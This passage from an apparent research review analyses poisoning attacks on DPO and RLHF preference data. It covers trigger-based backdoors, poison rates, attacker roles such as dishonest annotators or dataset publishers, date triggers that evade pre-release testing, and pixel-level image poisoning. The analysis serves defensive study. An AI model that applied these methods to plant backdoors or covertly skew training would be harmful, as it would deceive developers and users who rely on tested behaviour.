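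In a log-linear policy, the exception needs a feature that combines the trigger with the kind of answer. A feature of the prompt alone would cancel, because both answers in a pair have the same prompt. The combined feature is zero for every honest pair, so only the ten poisoned pairs affect its coefficient, and they all push it in the same direction. The poisoned pairs also start with a lot of weight in the loss, because they contradict the general preference that the model is learning from the honest pairs.

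DPO can keep lowering the loss on the poisoned pairs by strengthening the exception, as it can with any preference that no label contradicts. Consistent with this, Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that backdoors grew stronger with more passes over the data. In one series of runs on Llama 2 7B with selected pairs, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's responses at an average of 2.1 after two passes and 3.4 after five, on a scale from 1 to 5.

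The same reasoning explains how a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. On prompts without the trigger, honest pairs still outnumber poisoned ones and preserve the general preference. The reasoning also suggests that the attack would be weaker if the trigger were common in honest prompts, because the honest labels on those prompts would contradict the exception.

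## How much poisoned data does it take, and who could supply it?

Published attacks on DPO mostly corrupt between 2% and 10% of the preference pairs, although Pathmanathan and colleagues report that 0.5% can be enough when the attacker selects the pairs and adds a trigger. At these rates, some models behave as the attacker intended almost every time the trigger appears, while others hardly change. A few percent of a large dataset is several thousand pairs, which the dataset's publisher could easily corrupt but an ordinary user could not.

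### Who can reach the data

An attacker's options depend on which parts of a preference pair they control.

| Source of the data | Can it flip labels? | Can it add new pairs? | Can it choose or edit prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only compares answers | yes, on assigned pairs | no | no |
| Annotator who also chats with the model | yes, on assigned pairs | yes, but the model writes the answers | yes, in their own chats |
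| Publisher of a dataset | yes | yes | yes |
| User who rates answers | only in their own chats | yes, but the model writes the answers | yes, in their own chats |
| AI judge | yes, possibly on every pair | no | no |

If InstructGPT's 40 or so labellers had shared the work equally, each would have labelled about 2.5% of the pairs, so one dishonest labeller could have reached a poison rate that has worked in some experiments. Reversing every label would be conspicuous, because that labeller would agree with the others only 27.4% of the time instead of the usual 72.6%. A cautious attacker would reverse labels on one topic and answer honestly on the rest. Some annotators also write the prompts, which would let an attacker add a trigger. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, for example, held conversations with a model and chose between its replies.

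A dataset's publisher controls the prompts, the answers and the labels. Developers often combine several public datasets, so even a fairly small one can supply a sizeable share of the total. Ten thousand pairs would make up 3% of the mix the Tülu 3 team used.

The publisher still has to persuade developers to use the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the publisher can do this by offering data that raises benchmark scores, because developers look for such data. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two models on poisoned datasets for three tasks, in five scenarios that differed in what the attacker controlled and how the developer used the data. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations of model, task and scenario, and the backdoors worked on 82–100% of test inputs containing the trigger. It is less certain whether developers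 would adopt such data, since they also care about who published it.

#### Users who rate answers

Users have less control. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can choose prompts and rate the answers but can't write them. The attacker phrases a prompt so that the model gives a true or a false statement with roughly equal probability, then upvotes the false one. Strong models can be prompted this way too. In a small test, GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement 43% of the time.

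Most of their experiments used KTO, a direct method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The poisoned answers made false claims about an animal that doesn't exist. In multiple-choice questions, the model picked a false claim about the animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. The false claims rarely appeared in its answers to open questions. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of such answers contained the attacker's content.

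Insecure code was easier to teach than false facts. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding questions contained the flaw the attacker wanted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than replacing what it knows.

They then repeated the fictional-animal experiment with DPO and described the result as comparable, reporting 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open answers. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either way it is far below 65%. The 5% is harder to dismiss, because KTO had almost no effect on open answers with the same amount of data. Still, this is weak evidence that a single user could poison a model trained with DPO.

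DPO also needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so a thumbs-up on a single answer isn't enough. A provider would have to match that answer with a rejected one, or show users two answers and ask which is better.

#### AI judges and customers

An AI judge could affect far more labels than any one person. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did all the judging, a fault in the judge could affect the whole dataset. An attacker would need to control the judge or write answers that mislead it. The risk is plausible, but experiments that alter finished pairs don't show how hard such an attack would be.

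For some preference pairs, Olmo 3's developers assume that the larger of two models wrote the better answer, rather than asking a judge. This leaves no judgement to corrupt, but anyone who could influence the larger model's answers could still influence what a model learns through DPO.

Sometimes the attacker is the person doing the fine-tuning. In that case, even harmless-looking preference pairs can weaken a model's refusals, as Yoon, Jeung and colleagues show in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*.

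#### Has it happened?

Hillel et al. and Wu et al. demonstrate attacks in experiments, but neither reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning the preference data of a deployed model. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because companies rarely publish their preference data and a backdoored model can behave normally until somebody uses the trigger.

The closest public example was accidental. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Those users weren't attackers, but the episode suggests that ratings can change how a widely used model behaves.

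### What 3% and 5% can do

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of DPO on poisoned preference data, covering 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning on clean data, then one pass of DPO on the poisoned data. They compared the result with the same model trained on clean pairs.

In one attack, researchers tried to make the model mention a particular name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration). They used GPT-4o-mini to work it into the chosen answer in 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, or about 4,800, and added a short, ordinary sentence to the prompt as the trigger. This attacker needs to edit both prompts and answers, so they resemble a dishonest dataset publisher more than a dishonest annotator.

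Attack success is the share of answers that mention the name when the trigger is present, minus the same share for the cleanly trained model. Averaged over the four names, it ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14b. Results for individual names varied widely. Llama-3-8b reached 86% for Trump but only 6% for Tesla. For immigration, Llama-3-8b reached 64.1%, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8b reached only 0.8%.

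Larger models were not consistently safer, as these average success rates show:

| Model family | Average attack success, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B: 8%; 1.5B: 29%; 3B: 16%; 7B: 31%; 14B: 78%; 32B: 54% |
| OLMo | 1B: 10%; 7B: 15% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B: 11%; 9B: 9% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 2%; 9B: 1% |
| Llama-2 | 7B: 67%; 13B: 12% |

Without the trigger, most models mentioned the names about as rarely as their clean versions did, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the attack. But Llama-2-13b mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, which users would soon notice.

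#### Making answers worse

The team's other attack lowered one quality of the model's answers (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following) whenever the trigger appeared. It used 3,098 pairs, or 5% of UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for each quality, so the team could choose pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed sharply on the quality they wanted to damage. They swapped the labels on those pairs and added the trigger. A reviewer who judged only overall quality would have little reason to object to these labels.

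Fu and colleagues used an independent reward model to score the results out of 100. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points. For Llama-3-8b, it fell from 63.7 to 15.8. Instruction-following fell by 15 to 48 points, but truthfulness fell by at most about 20 and honesty by at most about 12. The average drop across the four qualities ranged from 13 points for OLMo-1b to 33 for Qwen-2.5-32b.

These figures make larger models look more vulnerable than they are, because larger models start with higher helpfulness scores. OLMo-1b lost 31 points and Qwen-2.5-14b lost 53, but with the trigger present both gave very unhelpful answers, scoring 10.8 and 12.0 respectively.

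#### The choice of trigger

A model with a low attack success rate in this benchmark may still be vulnerable to a different trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack, success ranged from 5% to 97% on Llama-3-8b and from 2% to 99.5% on Qwen-1.5-14b. The ordinary sentence used in the main experiments was one of the weakest triggers for Llama-3-8b. Words and phrases that looked out of place in the prompt worked best. This fits the earlier reasoning about DPO's loss, since honest pairs rarely contain an odd phrase and so rarely counteract what the model learns about it.

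The team tried these other triggers on only two models, so it isn't clear whether a stronger one would also have worked on Yi-1.5-9b. They did train that model for longer, but after as many as five passes over the data, it still mentioned Tesla and Trump in fewer than 10% of its answers.

#### Triggers the model never saw

Backdoors can also respond to triggers that weren't in the training data. In one experiment, clean training prompts stated the year as 2022 or 2023, and poisoned prompts stated it as 2024 or 2025. The team then tested the models on other years as well. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was 63.0 for 2020, 27.5 for 2024, 28.2 for 2026 and 32.1 for 2027. Qwen-1.5-14b scored 62.7 for 2020, 18 for 2025 and about 19 for every other year from 2024 on. Version numbers gave a similar pattern.

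Rewording the trigger made the attack much less effective. The original sentence reduced Llama-3-8b's helpfulness by 48 points, while six paraphrases reduced it by 2 to 19 points.

In the year and version experiments, the models learned from the labels to behave differently on either side of a date, then applied the same rule to later dates. Fu and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once it is in use. That seems too strong, because nothing in the experiments suggests that a model was hiding its intentions. A backdoor tied to future dates is still a practical problem, because a model with one could pass every test a developer ran before release.

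### Are tiny amounts enough?

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. Their own formula doesn't support this. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate as a fraction. With no poison, $f$ is $e^{-7.41}$, or 0.06%. This matches the clean model, which mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 answers. At a poison rate of 3%, the right-hand side is 4.30 − 7.41 = −3.11, so $f$ is about 4.5%.

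| Poison rate | Answers that mention Tesla, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 160 pairs, the formula predicts six mentions in 8,552 answers instead of five, a difference nobody would notice. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. This adds few mentions until the frequency is already fairly high, so small amounts of poison have almost no effect, but moderate amounts can have a large one.

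A footnote confusingly describes both axes of the plot as logarithmic. The formula uses $r$, not its logarithm, so it gives a straight line only when the poison-rate axis is linear. A straight line on two logarithmic axes would mean a power law, $f = c\,r^k$, which could make small amounts of poison more effective than the formula implies. If $f$ were proportional to $r$ and reached 4.5% at a poison rate of 3%, it would be 0.15% at a rate of 0.1%, about twice what the formula gives.

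The formula is also an unreliable guide to what happens at 3%, where the main experiments provide a check:

| Model and name | Formula at 3% | Measured at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8b, Tesla | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Tesla | 6.5% | 65% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Trump | 71% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8b, Trump | 189% | 86% |

The last prediction is impossible because the formula has no upper limit, while a model can't mention Trump in more than 100% of its answers. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, the measured rate is ten times the predicted one. A more realistic curve would probably start flat, rise steeply and then level off, with the steep part at a different poison rate for each model and name. Small amounts of poisoned data could therefore work in some cases, but the formula can't be used to identify those cases.

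### Preferring the attacker's answer without writing it

A higher poisoning rate doesn't guarantee a more successful attack. Wu and colleagues mainly experimented with supervised fine-tuning, but they also tested DPO on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs used for training to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt concerned AI, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed this view and the rejected one gave similar information without it.

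The models learned to rank the poisoned pairs almost perfectly. After DPO, Pythia gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%. Qwen's figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, Pythia expressed the negative view only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%, up from 1% for both.

A likely explanation, which Wu and colleagues also suggest, is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the attacker's answer has a log-probability of −60, the rejected answer −80, and a third answer −45. The model strongly prefers the attacker's answer to the rejected one, but it is still far more likely to write the third. Tang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in training on clean data, where the models that ranked pairs best did not write the best answers.

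However, the 99% figures are for pairs that the models trained on, while the 30% and 7% figures are for new prompts, so some of the gap may come from poor generalisation rather than from the difference between ranking and writing. Testing how often the models wrote the attacker's view on the training prompts would help to separate these two causes. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

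PoisonBench provides separate evidence that the training method matters. When Fu and colleagues used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, the attack's average success rate rose from 4% to 86% for Phi-2, from 43% to 95% for Llama-3-8b, and from 82% to 97% for Qwen-1.5-14b. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly to write the attacker's text, whereas DPO uses that text only as one side of a comparison.

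The attacker's goal probably matters too. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B had an average success rate of 31% in PoisonBench with 3% of the data poisoned, but only 7% in this experiment with 10% poisoned. In PoisonBench the model had to mention a name after a fixed phrase, which is a simpler behavior than expressing an opinion whenever a certain subject comes up, as it had to here. The two teams also started from different fine-tuned versions of the model, so the comparison is loose.

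After DPO on the poisoned data, the usual helpfulness score still rose by 1 point for Pythia and 18 points for Qwen. A developer who saw Qwen's gain would have little reason to suspect the data. The gains may well come from the honest 90% of pairs, since Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the models before DPO, not with DPO models trained on clean data.

### Poisoned pairs with correct labels

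An attacker may not need false labels to poison a model that reads images as well as text. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned DPO training by slightly changing the images while keeping every prompt, answer and label correct. A human reviewer would see, for example, a photo of a green traffic light, a chosen answer that called it green and a rejected answer that called it red.

The attacker calculates how each pixel in the image affects the pair's DPO gradient, then adjusts the pixels slightly so that training on the pair moves the model toward the behaviour the attacker wants. In this case, training on altered photos of green lights taught the model to call red lights green. The attack has no trigger, so the model makes this mistake on unaltered photos.

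Jian and Yang compared their attack with simpler ones on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The figures show how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer:

| Mistake the attacker wants | Poison rate | Altered images, correct labels | Flipped labels | Random changes to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 2.5% |
| Calling a red car blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
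| Calling a red traffic light green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 1.0% |

Flipping labels worked slightly better on two of the three tasks, so the main advantage of altering images is that it is harder to detect. The poisoned models still answered correctly about Biden, blue cars and green lights, and lost little or no accuracy on general image questions. The attack also worked on larger models, though size had no consistent effect.

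Most of the attack's success came from the altered images. When the attacker picked altered pairs at random instead of selecting the most influential ones, the success rate fell by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

This attacker has to contribute new pairs and needs a copy of the starting model to calculate the changes. If the model is open, anyone can download its weights. The method may not carry over to text, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by amounts too small to see.

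The narrow goal may have helped the attack. Clean pairs on the same subject usually work against poisoned pairs that have no trigger, but a general dataset of image questions may contain few pairs about the colour of traffic lights.

### Does the share or the number matter?

These results are all for particular poison rates, but the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share. If an attack's success depends on the share, a developer can weaken it by adding honest data. If it depends on the number, adding honest data won't help, and a few hundred pairs might be enough even in a very large dataset. One determined user could supply that many within days.

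The best-known evidence on how many poisoned examples an attack needs comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning.

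Hillel and colleagues found something similar with user ratings and KTO. In an experiment on false financial news, they varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model picked the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They propose that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples concern other subjects and don't counteract them. But the model picked the false headline 34% of the time even without poisoning, and at ordinary amounts of poisoned data, the false news had little effect on its open-ended answers. They didn't repeat this experiment with DPO.

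The figure of 250 may not carry over to DPO. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, each poisoned example directly raises the probability of the attacker's text. A DPO pair raises it only relative to that of another answer, and the results of Wu and colleagues show how far a relative gain can fall short of a direct one. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. In PoisonBench, about 4,800 poisoned pairs made Llama-3-8b mention Tesla in only 6% of its answers when the trigger was an ordinary sentence. That is almost 20 times as many examples as in the pretraining study, with far less effect.

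The theory of DPO suggests that the amount of poisoned data needed depends on whether the attack uses a trigger. Without one, honest labels on similar prompts counteract the poisoned ones. In the example with 100 labels on the egg pair, reversing the 62–38 split took 24 flips. With 1,000 labels split in the same proportion, it would take 240, so the share of labels flipped matters more than the number. Honest pairs on unrelated subjects would make less difference, and Hillel and colleagues make the same point about clean ratings.

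When an attack uses a rare trigger, adding honest pairs lowers the poison rate without directly counteracting the attack, so the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than the rate. This reasoning applies most clearly to a log-linear policy. In a real network, all pairs affect the same parameters, so training on many honest pairs could still weaken a backdoor that only a few poisoned pairs support.

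PoisonBench can't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the data, because Fu and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed. When they raised the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%, the number of poisoned pairs also rose, from about 16 to about 8,000. A direct test would train DPO models on the same few hundred poisoned pairs mixed with increasing amounts of honest data. If the backdoor still worked after training on the largest dataset, developers could not rely on dilution to protect them.

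## Is DPO easier to poison than PPO-based RLHF?

DPO is probably easier to backdoor than PPO-based RLHF, but the figures people usually quote as evidence aren't comparable. They are that an attacker has to corrupt only 0.5% of the preference pairs to poison DPO, when the pairs are picked for their influence on training, and about 4% to poison PPO, when the pairs are picked at random. When both methods were trained on data with randomly picked poisoned pairs, one study found them about equally vulnerable and another found DPO far more vulnerable. Neither study settles the question, because one tested both methods at only a single, high poison rate and the other gave them different training settings.

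### Where the two figures come from

Both figures appear in the abstract of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 preprint. The team measured the DPO figure and took the PPO figure from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich.

Rando and Tramèr put the poisoning threshold for PPO at 5%. The trigger has no visible effect in the sample answers they print from models trained with 4% of the pairs poisoned. Their introduction mentions 4%, but as the poisoning rate that cut the reward model's accuracy to about 30%.

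The two studies have similar setups. Both used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs and 5% is about 2,100. Both added a trigger to the end of the prompt and flipped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as the better one. Both included Llama 2 7B among their models.

### Reward models are easy to poison, but PPO models are harder

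Rando and Tramèr first tested how poisoning affects the reward model. They measured how often it gave the safer of two answers a higher score. For some runs they picked pairs at random, and for others they selected the pairs with the largest gap between the two answers, according to a clean reward model. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Poison rate | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger, random pairs | Accuracy with the trigger, selected pairs |
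|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 26.9% |

(The first accuracy column is for random poisoning; the figures for selected poisoning are similar.)

An accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually prefers the more harmful answer. If the trigger reversed all its rankings, accuracy would fall from 73% to 27%, so the reversal at 10% is almost complete. 212 random pairs were enough to push accuracy below 50%. Without the trigger, accuracy didn't fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was about as vulnerable, and six other triggers gave similar results.

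Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models. Each trained model answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. The backdoor appeared at a poison rate of 5% in both sizes and was stronger at 10%. Below 5%, the reward model favoured harmful answers when the trigger was present, but the language model didn't learn to write them.

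A likely reason is that PPO can only reinforce answers the model generates. Suppose a model that usually refuses harmful requests gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 prompts containing the trigger. At a poison rate of 5%, one pass over the data contains about 2,100 such prompts, so the model generates about 21 harmful answers for the reward model to score highly. At 0.5%, it generates only about two. Rando and Tramèr give a similar explanation, which is that extra poisoned pairs make the reward model more confident and put the trigger in more of the prompts used for PPO training.

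In DPO, the harmful answer is already in the preference pair, so the model doesn't have to write it first. This is a reason to expect DPO to be easier to backdoor even when the attacker picks pairs at random.

The PPO attack also depends on the developer using the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If the prompts were separate, the trigger would never appear during PPO, and the model would have little chance to learn to respond to it.

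#### Narrow and universal backdoors

The 5% threshold is for a universal backdoor, which makes the model comply with any kind of harmful request. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% was enough. That backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but had limited effect on other subjects.

A universal backdoor also worked at a 3% poison rate if PPO made two passes over the prompts instead of one, though it was weaker than the one at 5%. The model trains on more triggered prompts in two passes at 3% than in one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. This is some evidence that adding honest data protects PPO, but the second pass repeats the same prompts, which may help an attacker less than new ones would.

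PPO seems to have made the backdoor broader as well as harder to plant. Models given only supervised fine-tuning on data poisoned at rates of 5% and 10% didn't apply the harmful behaviour to new prompts and topics. The reward model had learned a general rule about what the trigger meant, and PPO then trained the language model to follow that rule across many kinds of prompt.

### What selecting the pairs adds

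Pathmanathan and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, mostly with beta at 0.1. They evaluated each model on 200 test prompts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it complies fully). A clean reward model also scored the answers with and without the trigger, and the difference measured the strength of the backdoor.

For Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data, GPT-4's average ratings were:

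| Poisoned pairs | Harmfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 3.43 |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the ratings were about 2.3 with either selected or random pairs, so 0.5% random poison probably had no effect. By this measure, 212 selected pairs did as much damage as about 1,700 random ones, which is the result behind the 0.5% figure.

The results from the clean reward model are less striking. These are the backdoor strengths for all three models after five passes, where a higher number means a stronger backdoor:

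| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Selection clearly helps on every model. But with 0.5% selected poison, the backdoor was only about half as strong as with 4% random poison on Mistral, and slightly less than half as strong on Gemma. It took 1% selected poison to at least come close to 4% random poison on all three models, and on Mistral it did much better. Selection therefore reduced the number of poisoned pairs needed by a factor of about four, rather than the eight that GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 suggest.

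Those ratings are also somewhat noisy. When the share of randomly poisoned data rose from 4% to 5%, GPT-4's rating fell from 3.43 to 2.93, even though the backdoor became stronger as measured by the reward model.

The number of training passes also matters. After only two passes, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data did hardly more damage to Llama 2 than poisoning data at random, by GPT-4's ratings. The quoted contrast compares DPO after five passes with PPO after one.

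Without a trigger, attacking DPO took far more data. Even when the attacker selected which pairs to flip, it took 25% of them to do as much damage as flipping 50% at random. That 25% is more than 10,000 pairs, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical.

### Comparing like with like

Pathmanathan and colleagues also trained PPO and DPO models on data with 10% random poison. They set beta to 0.1 for both methods and gave DPO two passes over the data, to match one pass for the reward model and one for PPO. The poison affected both methods about equally. They concluded that DPO is no more vulnerable than PPO to random poison, since backdoors start to work in both methods at around 4% to 5% poisoned data.

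The direct comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because its 10% poisoning rate is well above both thresholds. If an attack needed to poison 2% of the data for DPO and 5% for PPO, both could be thoroughly poisoned at 10%. Only a comparison at lower rates could show which method can be poisoned with less data.

No study directly compares DPO and PPO when the attacker selects which preference pairs to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that selecting pairs by reward gap did not make Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO more efficient. They suspect that PPO's two stages weaken the effect of selection, because the poisoned pairs influence the language model only through the reward model.

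This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because selection gave no consistent advantage against the reward model, which is trained before PPO begins. The reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, and in a linear model a flipped label shifts the gradient of either loss by a fixed amount, so selection should help against the reward model if it helps against DPO. At 0.5% poisoning, selected pairs did less damage to the reward model than random ones, leaving its accuracy at 49.1% instead of 42.5%. At 3% they did more damage, and at 5% there was no difference.

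One reason may be that random poisoning alone had reversed most of the reward model's rankings, which left few more for selective poisoning to reverse.

The second stage could still matter because PPO doesn't use the answers in the preference pairs. An attacker who carefully chose a pair for its answers can then influence the model only through the prompt and what the reward model has learned, and so loses part of the benefit. But Rando and Tramèr tried only one way of selecting pairs across the whole dataset, and it may not have suited PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues leave it to future work to find the pairs that most influence a PPO model. Until someone does, the failure of one method is weak evidence that PPO resists carefully selected poisoned pairs.

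Selecting influential pairs to poison is also harder in practice than the 0.5% figure suggests. The attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the developer's model trained on clean data, because the influential pairs differ between models. A dataset's publisher might manage this if the developer starts from a well-known open model, but a single annotator could not. Selected pairs can also be easier to detect, since one filter that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried caught many more of them than of random pairs.

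### A theorem that favours DPO

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion for a different kind of attack. It shows that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model.

The attacker in this theory adds new pairs instead of flipping labels. They know everything about the training process and can write a pair of answers with any difference in features they want. The theory assumes a log-linear language model and a linear reward model. The DPO loss includes a quadratic penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on the distance between the trained and reference weights.

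Nika and colleagues first work out the minimum number of pairs that an attack on DPO needs. If the attacker tolerates almost no error, it is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \ge \frac{\lambda D^2}{0.28} - n$$

where $D$ is the distance between the target weights and the reference weights, and $n$ is the number of honest pairs. The penalty pulls the trained model back toward the reference model, and the pull grows with distance, so a distant target takes more pairs. They then work out a number of pairs that is always enough to poison RLHF. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio, and the theorem states that DPO needs at least that many times as many poisoned pairs as RLHF.

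An example shows what this guarantees. Suppose there are 1,000 honest pairs, $\lambda$ is 1, beta is 0.1 and both methods use the same features:

| Distance to the target | Pairs DPO needs, at least | Pairs RLHF needs, at most | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no useful minimum | 7,200 | none |
| 100 | 35,000 | 72,000 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 322,000 | 219,000 | 1.47 |

In the first row, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem gives no useful bound. In the second row, the theorem guarantees only that poisoning DPO takes at least 0.48 times as many pairs as poisoning RLHF, so DPO could be either easier or harder to poison. The theorem proves that DPO is harder to poison only in the last row, where the attacker would have to add hundreds of thousands of pairs to a dataset of 1,000.

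Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when the attacker's target is too close to the reference model or the honest dataset is too large. They consider this a mild restriction, since the target often differs a lot from the reference model. The example suggests the restriction is more serious, because the bound has to be well above zero before it favours DPO.

The penalty is a bigger problem. Ordinary DPO doesn't have one, and setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the minimum negative at any distance. Even when both methods have a penalty, the same $\lambda$ affects them unequally, because RLHF's penalty applies to the reward weights and DPO's applies to the change in the language model's weights. The reward weights need to be only beta times as large as that change to produce the same final model. With beta at 0.1, the same $\lambda$ therefore penalises DPO 100 times as heavily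 for reaching the same model.

With matching penalties, the two methods would solve the same problem in this setting, and an attacker would need the same number of pairs for each. Shi and colleagues likewise observe that DPO and reward learning estimate the same weights in such models. The theorem is correct, but it seems to reflect the choice of penalty more than any natural resistance to poisoning in DPO.

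### Other attacks on reward models

Other attacks show that 4% or 5% isn't a fixed threshold for methods that use a reward model. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes RankPoison, an attack that flips selected labels to make a model write longer answers. It starts with pairs in which the labeller preferred the shorter answer, since flipping those rewards length. It then discards pairs whose answers get very different scores from a clean reward model, and picks the remaining pairs whose answers differ most in length.

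RankPoison therefore avoids the kind of pair that Pathmanathan and colleagues looked for, where flipping the label raises the clean model's loss the most. An attacker who wants harmful answers can target the pairs with the largest gaps, while one who only wants longer answers has reason to leave the reward model's other judgements unchanged. *Best-of-Venom* reports that the language model trained against the poisoned reward model wrote longer answers. The effect of selected poison can therefore survive the second stage, at least when the attacker wants something the model already does some of the time.

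*Best-of-Venom*, by Baumgärtner and colleagues, describes an attack meant to make a model mention one of six companies, groups or organisations in a positive or negative way. The attack worked without a trigger at a poison rate of 1%. The team used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest.

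The researchers injected 3,500 poisoned pairs into Stanford Human Preferences (1% of its size) and 2,000 into the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). On average, the poisoned reward models preferred the attacker's answer to the original chosen one in 80% to 95% of pairs. The researchers counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target in the wanted tone increased and appeared in at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. With a positive tone on HH-RLHF, each of the six targets appeared in at least 95% of answers.

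However, this attacker had also poisoned the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model was writing some of the answers the attacker wanted before the first round. The attack succeeded whenever such answers made up more than 5.3% of the model's output. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions that often. As with PPO, the reward model can favour an answer only if the language model writes it.

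They also used a clean reward model to select from the poisoned language model's answers. In the early rounds, it rarely selected one that mentioned the target, even when such answers were available. The attack depended on both the language model producing such answers and the reward model scoring them highly.

### Poisoning several training stages

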